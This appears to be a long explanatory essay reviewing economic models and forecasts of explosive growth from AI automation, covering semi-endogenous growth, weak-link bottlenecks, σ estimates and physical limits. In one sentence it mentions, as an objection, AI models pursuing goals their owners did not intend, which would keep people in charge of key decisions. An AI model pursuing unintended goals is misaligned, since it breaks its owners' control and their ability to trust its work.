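In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) treat AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. They consider its use in producing goods separately from its use in finding ideas, because the two affect growth quite differently.

Today, a country that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. If machines took over all production, including the production of more machines, while research went on as before, that shortage would disappear, and the stock of machines could grow at a constant rate even without new ideas. For example, if a machine's yearly output is worth 40 percent of its cost, and a quarter of output goes into new machines, the stock grows by 10 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear.

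New ideas then speed up the copying. If technology improves by 1.3 percent a year, the growth rate of the machine stock rises in the same proportion, doubling from 10 percent to 20 percent in about 54 years. Aghion and colleagues distinguish this explosion, in which growth rises without limit but is finite at every date, from one in which output becomes infinite within a finite time.

How fast the stock grows depends on what a machine costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that enough computing hardware to match a human brain would cost about 15,000 dollars. At that price, even without technological progress, their model gives growth above 30 percent a year if the economy reinvests at least a fifth of its output, a share that many countries have saved.

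The estimate is fragile, though. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, which is within the range they consider, the economy would have to reinvest all its output. If the cost of computation halves every two and a half years, as they assume, prices could fall enough to make up for this in a little over eight years. They also leave out robot bodies, but mention that an industrial robot for a job such as welding costs around 100,000 dollars. Adding that to the cost of every digital worker raises the required reinvestment from 20 percent of output to about 83 percent. Mass production would make robots cheaper, but the calculation is still much more convincing for office work, which doesn't need a body, than for physical work such as construction.

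Suppose instead that machines take over research but people still have to make the goods. Output can then increase the research effort but not the production workforce. This is the earlier case in which only machines grow with output, so growth accelerates only if β is below 1.5, well under Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect automating research alone to raise long-run growth without making it explosive. In their version of the model, automation raises technology's growth rate from about a third of the population growth rate to about half of it.

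They give two reasons why machines might face a lower β than people do. First, a laboratory could run many copies of its best digital researcher, which would avoid the decline in average talent that Ekerdt and Wu describe as a human profession grows. Their estimate, which allows for that decline, is equivalent to a β of about 1.7, still slightly too high. Second, digital researchers could be larger as well as more numerous. People exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing, so ten people can't combine into one mind that holds ten times as many ideas. A machine might do something like that, but nobody has measured how much it would help.

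Even unlimited research capacity might not speed up growth if companies had no reason to use it. In models based on creative destruction, a firm pays for research because a better product earns it a temporary monopoly. Faster progress shortens that monopoly because rivals improve on the product sooner. Firms therefore invest only as long as innovation remains profitable. Many of these models already assume that money can buy research without researchers, and they still produce steady growth. Trammell and Korinek describe one example, from the appendix to Aghion and colleagues' chapter, in which automating part of research slows growth. This incentive problem is a more serious objection than diminishing returns, because a larger research workforce doesn't solve it. It applies less to government-funded research, or to a company that improves AI mainly for its own use.

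If machines do both production and research, explosive growth requires little else. When natural resources account for 5 percent of production and machines for the rest, growth becomes hyperbolic at any β below 20. Machines don't have to do all the research, since at β = 3.1 a machine share of about 16 percent in research is enough.

Trammell and Korinek also argue that this state could arrive without any sudden breakthrough. If a machine that can do every job is possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Suppose it costs ten times as much as the worker it would replace, and wages double every 41 years, as American income per person has done. The machine becomes worth buying after about 136 years. But this requires wages to keep rising for more than a century, which is doubtful under the semi-endogenous model if the number of researchers stops growing.

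### Putting odds on it

To turn these models into a forecast, Davidson put the chance of developing a "virtual worker" by 2080 at about 45 percent. A virtual worker is an AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. If machines could replace workers, he thought there was an 80 percent chance that they would tend to drive growth above 30 percent a year, and a 25 percent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent this. That gives a 60 percent chance of explosive growth once such machines exist. Multiplying by 45 percent, and adding a little for causes other than AI, gives about a 30 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100.

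In the main text of the report, Davidson says only "more than 10 percent", which he gets by multiplying a chance of at least 30 percent that the AI is developed by a chance of at least a third that it then causes explosive growth. He admits that on a different day he might have put the 30 percent at 15 or 60. He thinks it more likely, at about 40 percent, that growth in world income per person will fall below 1.5 percent a year. The model he finds most plausible predicts that growth will slow without advanced AI.

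Economists who forecast long-run growth were far more confident that it would not speed up dramatically. In a survey that Christensen and colleagues published in 2018, no expert gave more than a 10 percent chance that income per person would grow by an average of more than 6 percent a year until 2100. The survey showed them twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention AI, so we can't tell whether they had considered and rejected this argument. On average, they rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10.

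Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. The arguments in favour are the feedback between output and ideas, the speed at which a digital workforce could expand, and the one-off jump in output if machines took over many tasks within a few years. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all human work, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. (They cite Davidson's 30 percent as if it were also conditional on such AI, but the comparable figure is his 60 percent.)

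Regulation is among the objections they take most seriously. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which governments can find and inspect, and a law could require human supervision in hospitals and courts. But a country that held back would give up a huge gain in wealth and military strength, so they expect restraint to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it. They also cite England's ban on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Parliament eventually repealed the ban. This example is more relevant to one country trying to keep a technology to itself than to many countries agreeing not to use one.

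A second objection is that companies may not trust AI enough to let it work unsupervised. If models invent facts or pursue goals their owners didn't intend, people will have to keep making the important decisions, and their speed will limit economic growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one does can still be high. They give five of them a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing it and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance. If we assume 20 percent for each of the five and 5 percent for each of the four, and treat them as independent, the chance that none prevents explosive growth is only about 27 percent. Their own estimate is higher, about 50 percent, because they expect the objections to be correlated. They argue that if intelligence turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will get around most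 of the obstacles, and if not, several will hold at once. That is plausible, but nobody can estimate the correlation, which accounts for much of the difference between the two figures.

### A condition with four terms

The earlier models treat technology as a single quantity with a single β, and 3.1 is too high for automated research alone to cause an explosion. But some technologies improve much faster than others, and the fastest are the ones that AI runs on. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a semi-endogenous model in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. Growth in it becomes superexponential, which is what they mean by "explosive", when

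$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\beta_A} > 1$$

Each f is the share of one sector's work that machines do in place of people. The sectors are the production of goods and services (Y) and research on AI software (S), chip hardware (H) and all other technology (A). Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in one of the three kinds of research. The symbol α is the share of production that goes to ordinary capital, so 1 − α is labour's share.

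The number of digital workers depends on how many chips there are, how good the chips are and how efficiently the software uses them. Each term in the condition represents one way that a 1 percent increase in digital workers can raise their number further.

- In production, the extra workers eventually raise output by $f_Y$ percent, once ordinary machines and buildings have grown to match. The extra output buys more chips.
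- In software research, they raise the research effort by $f_S$ percent. Software gets $f_S/\beta_S$ percent better before the growing difficulty of the problems uses up the extra effort. Better software lets the same chips run more workers.
- In hardware research, they make chips $f_H/\beta_H$ percent better in the same way.
- In other research, they improve general technology by $f_A/\beta_A$ percent. Output rises by more than this, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital, so we divide by 1 − α. Again, the extra output buys chips.

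If these four contributions add up to more than 1 percent, the extra workers have produced an even larger number of new workers, and each round is larger than the last. If they add up to less than 1 percent, the rounds shrink and growth needs a growing population, as before.

For the whole economy, β is Bloom and colleagues' 3.1. For chips it is 0.2, from the fifty-year record of Moore's law, and for software it is about 1. With labour's share at 0.6, the condition becomes

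$$f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1$$

If machines do the same share of the work in all four sectors, that share must exceed 1/7.54, or about 13 percent. If they work only in software and hardware research, it must exceed 1/6, or about 17 percent. If they work only in hardware research, 20 percent is enough. Earlier models were less favourable because the last term, for automating all other research, is only 0.54 and can't reach the threshold by itself.

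These percentages are surprisingly low, but passing the threshold doesn't make growth fast. At a total of exactly 1, growth is exponential, and just above 1 it accelerates so slowly that the acceleration could take centuries to notice. To forecast growth, we also need to know how fast the inputs are growing at the start.

### Six years to a singularity

In a simulation calibrated to recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues let machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work everywhere else. Output became infinite within six years. The simulation assumes this much automation, so it doesn't predict whether or when AI will be able to do all software research.

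With β at 1 for software, each improvement provides just enough extra digital researchers to offset the harder problems ahead. If machines did all the software research and nothing else, the total would be exactly 1, and software would improve at a constant rate. Automating just 5 percent of the other work adds 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research. Chips then improve faster and output buys more of them, so software progress accelerates.

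The simulated explosion comes so soon partly because AI is already improving far faster than the economy grows. At B = 0.2, an economy growing by 3 percent a year would take 167 years to reach infinite output, while by the same formula a technology that doubles every year would take about seven. This is only an illustration, because the simulation has several technologies that grow at different rates, but it suggests that the short forecast depends on treating an improvement in AI as an equal increase in the number of workers. If software that is twice as efficient amounts to less than twice as many researchers, the feedback is weaker and the explosion comes later.

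In the formula, plentiful work on some tasks can also make up for scarce work on others, but Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads fast enough.

### How much depends on chips and software

The next table shows the condition for other values of β, with everything else unchanged. Machines must do more than the share of the work given in the middle columns, so a figure of 100 percent or more means no amount of automation would be enough. The last column gives the total for the simulated case, which must be above 1.

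| β for software | β for hardware | Same share in all sectors | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone | Total with all software research and 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 18% | 25% | 33% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14% | 18% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 46% | 155% | 310% | 0.42 |

The low thresholds come almost entirely from the estimate for chips. The six-year explosion depends more on the estimate for software and does not occur if β for software is above about 1.5.

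Trammell and Korinek caution that estimates like the 0.2 for chips assume the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. But chipmakers also use advances in optics, chemistry and materials. If much of their progress came from those fields, automating the chipmakers' own research would achieve less than the formula implies.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) adjust the same estimate in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note. They use the inverse of β, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. They start at 5 for chips, then cut this to 3 because human thinking is only about 60 percent of what goes into chip research, and AI researchers wouldn't replace the equipment and other inputs that make up the rest. They double it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train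 more capable AI, then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They accept that it should be lower still because current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

Most of these adjustments are guesses, and the largest one raises the figure. Without it, the figure would be 3 or less, which corresponds to the second row of the table or worse. They still think there is about a 65 percent chance that automating chip design would by itself make AI progress accelerate, if regulation and other human obstacles didn't interfere.

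The estimates for software are closer to the critical value. In the same note, the inverse of β is 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning and scheduling), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for one class of problem-solving programs. All four exceed 0.67, the threshold for the simulated explosion. But software researchers also need computers to run experiments, and adjusting for this gives a plausible range of 0.5 to 2. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that automated software research would accelerate on its own at about 50 percent.

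This range is hard to narrow with existing data. The number of software researchers and the computing power they use have grown together, so we can't easily tell which produced the progress. If it was mainly the computing power, a million digital researchers sharing today's machines would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Even an accurate estimate of β describes only the range of technology that people have already explored. As chips or algorithms approach the limits set by physics and mathematics, β must rise, and the total eventually falls below 1. Davidson and colleagues therefore accept that any acceleration is the early part of an S-shaped curve. The important economic question is whether GWP growth would reach 30 percent a year before the curve flattened. A few more doublings in chip quality might not be enough for that, but twenty probably would be. Fifty years of steady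 progress are good evidence about the next few doublings, but extending the trend to twenty is far more speculative, especially if digital researchers would get through them in a decade.

### How much research machines already do

Davidson and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. Trammell and Korinek quote a March 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

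That share can't be compared directly with the 17 percent threshold, because the threshold applies to all the work in both software and chip research, and writing code is only part of either job. If programming takes a fifth of a software researcher's time and AI does all of it, AI has automated 20 percent of the work, which contributes 0.2 to the total. Researchers still have to decide what to try and interpret the results. The share of code also doesn't measure automation in chip research, which matters most in the formula, since a chip company has to test materials and manufacturing processes as well as designs.

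Spending might be a better guide. In the simple version of the model, the share of tasks that machines do equals their share of the cost of the work. Trammell and Korinek cite research by Besiroglu and colleagues finding that capital's share of the cost of AI research is substantial and rising faster and faster. But much of this money pays for computers that train models and run experiments, which adds to the researchers' equipment without replacing any researchers. Counting all of this spending would greatly exaggerate how far automation has gone.

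These thresholds also seem to weaken Davidson's answer to a common objection. Firms have automated production and research for decades without any rise in growth, and Davidson replied that AI would have to automate work much faster and more widely than before. If automating a fifth of chip research is enough, it is less clear why earlier automation had no effect. Engineers have used software to lay out and check their chips since long before modern AI, yet chip density kept growing at the same 35 percent a year. One possible explanation is that automated work becomes so cheap that it makes up little of the total cost. The share that counts towards the thresholds would then be much smaller than the share of tasks that machines perform, and the thresholds would be harder to reach than they look.

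If AI becomes able to replace researchers, the initial effect could be large whether or not the total exceeds 1. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million digital researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. The combined computing power of these chips had doubled roughly every ten months for six years, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. Only part of it would go to research, and the pace would have to slow as chips took up more of the economy. But a research effort that grew even half as fast would far outpace the 4 percent annual growth in research effort that has kept American economic growth steady.

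### The argument without the ancient figures

None of the values in the 2026 condition depends on how many people lived in 10,000 BCE. The value for general research comes from American data since the 1930s, the one for chips from data since 1971, and the one for software from even more recent work. Erdil and Besiroglu write that they would still find the case for explosive growth persuasive if the semi-endogenous model turned out to describe economic history poorly. Their calculation about the cost of digital workers doesn't use the feedback between output and ideas.

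Davidson gives the long record some weight. He assigns about 80 percent probability to theories in which ideas drive growth, partly because they offer a simple explanation for both the acceleration and its end. He also made a separate forecast from the historical figures alone. On average, the growth rate rose by about 40 percent each time GWP doubled. He simulated the future by drawing at random from past changes in the growth rate, with more weight on recent ones. This gave a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2093 and a 15 percent chance that it never comes. All the weaknesses of the ancient data also affect these results, and the simulation leaves out the demographic transition, the main reason to think that the old pattern stopped.

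The ancient record is useful mainly as a precedent. If population and ideas did raise each other for thousands of years, the feedback has worked at least once in a real economy, despite wars, bad institutions and everything else the equations leave out. Anyone who considers the early population figures worthless, or the industrial revolution a one-off change, cannot use that precedent. For them, the argument from automation rests on models that economists have tested only in a period when people did nearly all the research. The models may be right about a world of digital researchers, but there would be no historical example of such feedback overcoming these obstacles.

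## Whether slow tasks and scarce resources hold growth back

Even if machines did most of the work in an economy, the tasks they can't do could still limit its output. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) uses them to illustrate weak links, which are essential tasks that hold back output when they improve slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to this idea.

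### An infinitely fast train

How much a slow task limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts.

At σ = 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for a courier who spends an hour on a train and an hour walking to make each delivery. A train twice as fast cuts the trip from 120 minutes to 90, so the courier can make a third more deliveries. A train ten times as fast cuts it to 66 minutes, and walking then takes 91 percent of the time, up from half. An infinitely fast train cuts the trip to 60 minutes, which doubles the number of deliveries, and only faster walking could raise it further. Economists call the similar rise in the share of spending that goes to whatever is slow to improve Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.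 Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve.

Software makes up about 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). If it became free and unlimited, that would be like removing 2 minutes from a 100-minute journey, and output would rise by 100/98, or about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes, then

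$$\frac{\text{output after}}{\text{output before}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of GDP that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| One half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |

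The second row assumes that half of what workers earn, or about a third of GDP, pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19 percent gain and cites it as a reason to expect modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

However, the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces are treated as idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and the total gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78 percent instead of 19. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, but many people would change jobs over a decade or two. For software, this correction makes little difference because few people would be free to move.

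Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in general mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and these should be upper limits for σ because they include the option of automating more tasks. Their other evidence is spending on computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of private business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have used so much more of it that its share would have risen.

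This is good evidence that σ has been below 1. But the gains in the table also depend on the exact value of σ, and no one has observed whether it stays the same when a third of an economy's work becomes free.

### Stuck with the tasks of 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much of past growth depended on automation. Their model has a fixed list of tasks, so tilling the soil is the same task whether farmers use a hoe, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor. Firms do each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. They switch when the costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

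To measure that gain, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines had taken over each task. In what they call their "heroic measurement", they used Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated them at different dates. Across American private business, the estimated share of tasks automated rose from about one third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. This implies that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

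Jones and Tonetti combined this with official productivity data and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They then calculated that if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become very good at a third of the tasks, but the other two thirds would have held back total output.

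The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the AI tool's dates. If automation was only half as fast as Deep Research estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but by their formula the minimum would be under 4 percent. A higher σ also gives odd results. At σ = 0.5, the loss is 134 percent of TFP growth, which would mean that everything except better machines had been lowering productivity by about 0.9 percent a year. Balsinde (2026) reports in *Past Automation and Future AI* that in a February 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti had attributed only about half of past growth to automation.

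### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which output funds research. Each new idea improves machines, which then take over more tasks in both factories and laboratories. Ideas get harder to find, with a β of 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate. In one simulation, machines improve at the rate Jones and Tonetti found for private business as a whole, and in the other, they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry.

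| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Initial growth in income per person | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | About 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but only after 75 years or more | Infinite income around 2060 |
| If people always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

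In the slower simulation, income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. The future looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything. The faster simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run American rate.

Jones and Tonetti use this model to explain why an explosion would be slow, but growth still speeds up for at least fifty years in both simulations. Some of the acceleration in the slower simulation, though, may come from an assumption that has little to do with automation. The historical figures imply that something unexplained has lowered productivity growth by 0.6 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag slowly fades. Removing it completely would add at least 0.6 points to growth, slightly more than that simulation's whole rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent by 2075.

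The very long-run outcome is even more sensitive. Jones and Tonetti also consider a middle case, in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes if

$$\frac{q + x/(1-\sigma)}{g} > 1$$

Here q is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5 percent a year), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the current growth of total output (3 percent a year). With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.98. Raising x to 1.75 percent, or raising σ slightly, would bring it to 1. A more exact calculation gives 0.95. At that value, growth in income per person eventually settles at 19 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent a year, though this takes a very long time. With half as much automation each year, the left-hand side would be 0.57 and growth would settle at about 1.3 percent.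 Which of these outcomes results depends on an AI tool's estimate of when American firms automated their work.

Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed, as they warned might happen. Balsinde's summary of the February talk puts infinite income about two centuries away and doesn't mention a simulation based on the computer industry. Jones's slides from May include that simulation, now called "Moore's Law everywhere", in which growth rises from 4.7 percent to 7.3 percent and then 13.0 percent. The blog Bayesian Investor dates the last figure to 2040 and reports that the newer version of the paper uses a σ of 0.2.

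### Corn, cars and colliders

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the chapter on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, used the weak-links argument in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's 2021 report. He calls growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely. His example is an Illinois farmer who used a single combine harvester to bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Productivity like that has made food so cheap that farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so further progress in farming barely raises GDP. More and more of the economy consists of things we want but haven't learned to do much faster, such as mending a broken leg or getting across town.

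Benjamin Jones also argues that even full automation might not be enough. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town sooner, and congestion might make the trip slower. A faster trip would require a new way of travelling. AI might invent one, but it would need experimental results to choose between theories. If getting those results required a larger particle collider, people would need a long time to build it.

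Davidson replied that AI could raise output a long way before such limits mattered. Some people already consume more than a million dollars' worth of goods and services a year. If everyone did, world income per person would be about a hundred times higher, which would take roughly 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year. Benjamin Jones objected that bringing everyone up to that level was a different problem, because many countries can't make full use of existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. Davidson thought AI could at least supply the skilled labour that poor countries lack.

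The example shows that a hundredfold rise doesn't require new kinds of products, but it would still require building far more houses, cars and power stations.

Davidson's second suggestion was that AI experts could provide medical advice, teaching and software in huge quantities without much new infrastructure. Benjamin Jones answered that even if AI made half of the economy's tasks infinitely productive, income would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson calculated a fourfold increase. They disagreed because they used different values of σ. Davidson used two thirds, and in the formula above a 50 percent gain corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. At 30 percent growth a year, a fourfold increase would take just over five years, and a 50 percent increase about a year and a half. With either value, a fixed set of AI services could produce a burst of very fast growth but couldn't sustain it.

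They also disagreed about the historical precedent. Davidson argued in his report that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise is possible. Benjamin Jones replied that ancient growth was so close to zero that the ratio could be almost anything, and that we know only that growth has risen by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio is uncertain, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent.

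Benjamin Jones ultimately found a decade of 30 percent annual growth more plausible than a century of it. A century at that rate would multiply income by about 250 billion.

### How fast would automation have to be?

The gains in the first table have a ceiling because the set of unlimited tasks stays fixed. If machines keep taking over new tasks, the ceiling keeps rising. This is why Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found in their 2026 model that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion as long as automation spreads fast enough.

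Jones and Tonetti's equations give an idea of how fast that is. Suppose machines do their tasks in unlimited amounts, and people move freely to the tasks that remain. If h is the share of tasks left to people, output per person is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

At σ = 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold each time h halves. For output to grow by 30 percent a year, h has to shrink by about 17 percent a year, ten times the historical rate of 1.7 percent. For growth to accelerate further, h has to shrink by a larger percentage each year.

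If people did 19 percent of tasks at the start, as in the 2023 estimate, ten years at this pace would leave them with 3 percent and raise output about 14-fold. If machines could never do those last tasks, growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve, so explosive growth could last one decade but not two.

Bayesian Investor thinks automation will be fast enough for growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that AI's ability to transfer what it learns from one task to another breaks the historical trend, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than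 people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

The point about old data is good. The forecast for physical work is weaker, because it mainly extrapolates from rapid progress on computer-based tasks to robots. Bayesian Investor also says that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, but this is true only if machines can expand whatever is still scarce. If energy becomes the weak link, for example, σ determines how much the shortage limits output, as it does for human work.

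Coey suggests several ways the model could understate growth. For example, new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas firms would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. A task becomes more profitable to improve as its share of spending grows, so targeting bottlenecks could weaken the drag considerably. But incentives don't guarantee success, since health care and construction already offer large rewards for saving labour, and Benjamin Jones counts services among the areas where productivity has been hard to raise.

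Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, such workers would be another kind of machine. They would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if firms could add them more quickly, so this objection is also largely about the pace of automation. A more distinct possibility is that AI makes research more efficient, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. β could then be lower in future than in the data.

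Much of the dispute is about the value of σ, how fast automation proceeds, and whether any essential tasks will always need people. Economists have better evidence on σ than on the other two. Their main estimate of the speed comes from an AI tool's reading of history, and they have almost no evidence on whether any essential tasks will always need people. Some tasks that people keep doing may not limit the rest of the economy. Fans may always want to watch human footballers, for instance, but a shortage of footballers wouldn't stop an economy from making more steel or medicine.

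### Land and energy

Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources. The models in earlier sections gave these a fixed share of production, such as 5 percent. This assumes a σ of 1 between natural resources and everything else, so enough machines can always make up for scarce land. With σ below 1, resources take a rising share of income as everything else becomes plentiful, and output approaches a ceiling.

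If everything except that 5 percent became unlimited, output could rise to at most 3.6 times today's level at σ = 0.3, 20 times at σ = 0.5 and 400 times at σ = 2/3 (last row of the first table). Technology can raise this limit by getting more from the same land, as plant breeders and farmers have done by raising crop yields. Long-run growth would then depend on how fast such improvements came.

A limit on the level of output prevents explosive growth only if the economy reaches it before growth reaches 30 percent a year. On Roodman's curve, an economy now growing by 3 percent a year would have to become 66 times larger before its growth reached 30 percent, so a ceiling of 20 times today's output would prevent explosive growth. If automation instead raised growth to 30 percent almost immediately, the economy could grow at that rate for up to 11 years before reaching that ceiling. Physical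 limits are therefore a stronger objection to a gradual acceleration than to a sudden one.

The same distinction applies to energy. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Solar panels that covered 1 percent of the Earth's surface and converted a fifth of the sunlight would supply roughly ten times as much. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30 percent a year would bring it to that level in about nine years. Efficiency gains, nuclear power or more panels would extend that period. So the amount of energy available on Earth doesn't rule out a decade of explosive growth, although fast growth can also end in collapse, as in Roodman's simulation of resource depletion.

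Expanding the energy supply quickly enough is a harder problem. At 30 percent annual growth with no gains in energy efficiency, the world would have to double its energy supply every two years and eight months.

### Delays, slow experiments and regulation

Construction time slows growth but doesn't cap output. Suppose an economy's stock of machines would grow by 30 percent a year if every new machine started work as soon as it was ordered. If building and installing each one takes two years, growth falls to about 20 percent, and a five-year delay cuts it to about 15 percent. Investing more can make up for this, but people can only invest so much. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth could require investing as much as 83 percent of output if every digital worker needs a robot, and construction delays would raise their estimates.

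New technologies have also spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of American households. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 competition run by the US military's research agency.

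AI might spread faster than electric motors did, because a digital worker can use existing computers and do existing jobs, whereas motors were most useful in factories redesigned around them. But firms may still have to reorganise to get the full benefit, especially if people check the work of AI systems and can't keep up.

Experiments create another kind of delay. A laboratory with more digital researchers can run many experiments at once and choose them better, but it can't shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years. Running experiments in parallel also helps little when each one depends on the result of the last. Ten two-year experiments in sequence take twenty years, however quickly AI analyses the results. Jones's essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* adds that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert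 and which hypothesis to test. Advanced AI could take over those decisions and replace some experiments with simulations, though simulations would only work where scientists already understand the subject well enough to trust them.

Governments and professions could slow growth further. Benjamin Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist being replaced, and airlines and pilots to oppose a technology that would make their planes and skills worthless. Davidson agrees that such resistance could delay growth significantly, but he thinks a region that allowed full automation would grow so fast that others would copy it or fall far behind. Erdil and Besiroglu expect much the same.

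How long this delay lasts depends on which country goes first. A region growing by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent would need about twenty years to produce half of world output if it started with 1 percent, but less than five if it started with a quarter. A small country would also have to import chips and machinery, and its suppliers could refuse to sell them. Davidson's argument is therefore much stronger for a country like the United States or China than for a small state with permissive laws.

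## Whether recent growth figures show an acceleration

In a gradual acceleration, growth would be one of the last figures to change. Machines would first have to account for a much larger share of income and become a larger part of the economy. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) turned this idea into a set of tests and applied them to American data from before the current wave of AI. It defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and concluded that one was not near.

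### Signs that should come first

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. The effect on growth depends on σ, which here measures how easily firms can replace labour with computing. If σ is above 1, firms spend a larger share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper. Computing, the fastest-improving input, then makes up a growing share of production, and growth accelerates because output can be used to buy more computing. If σ is below 1, labour limits growth.

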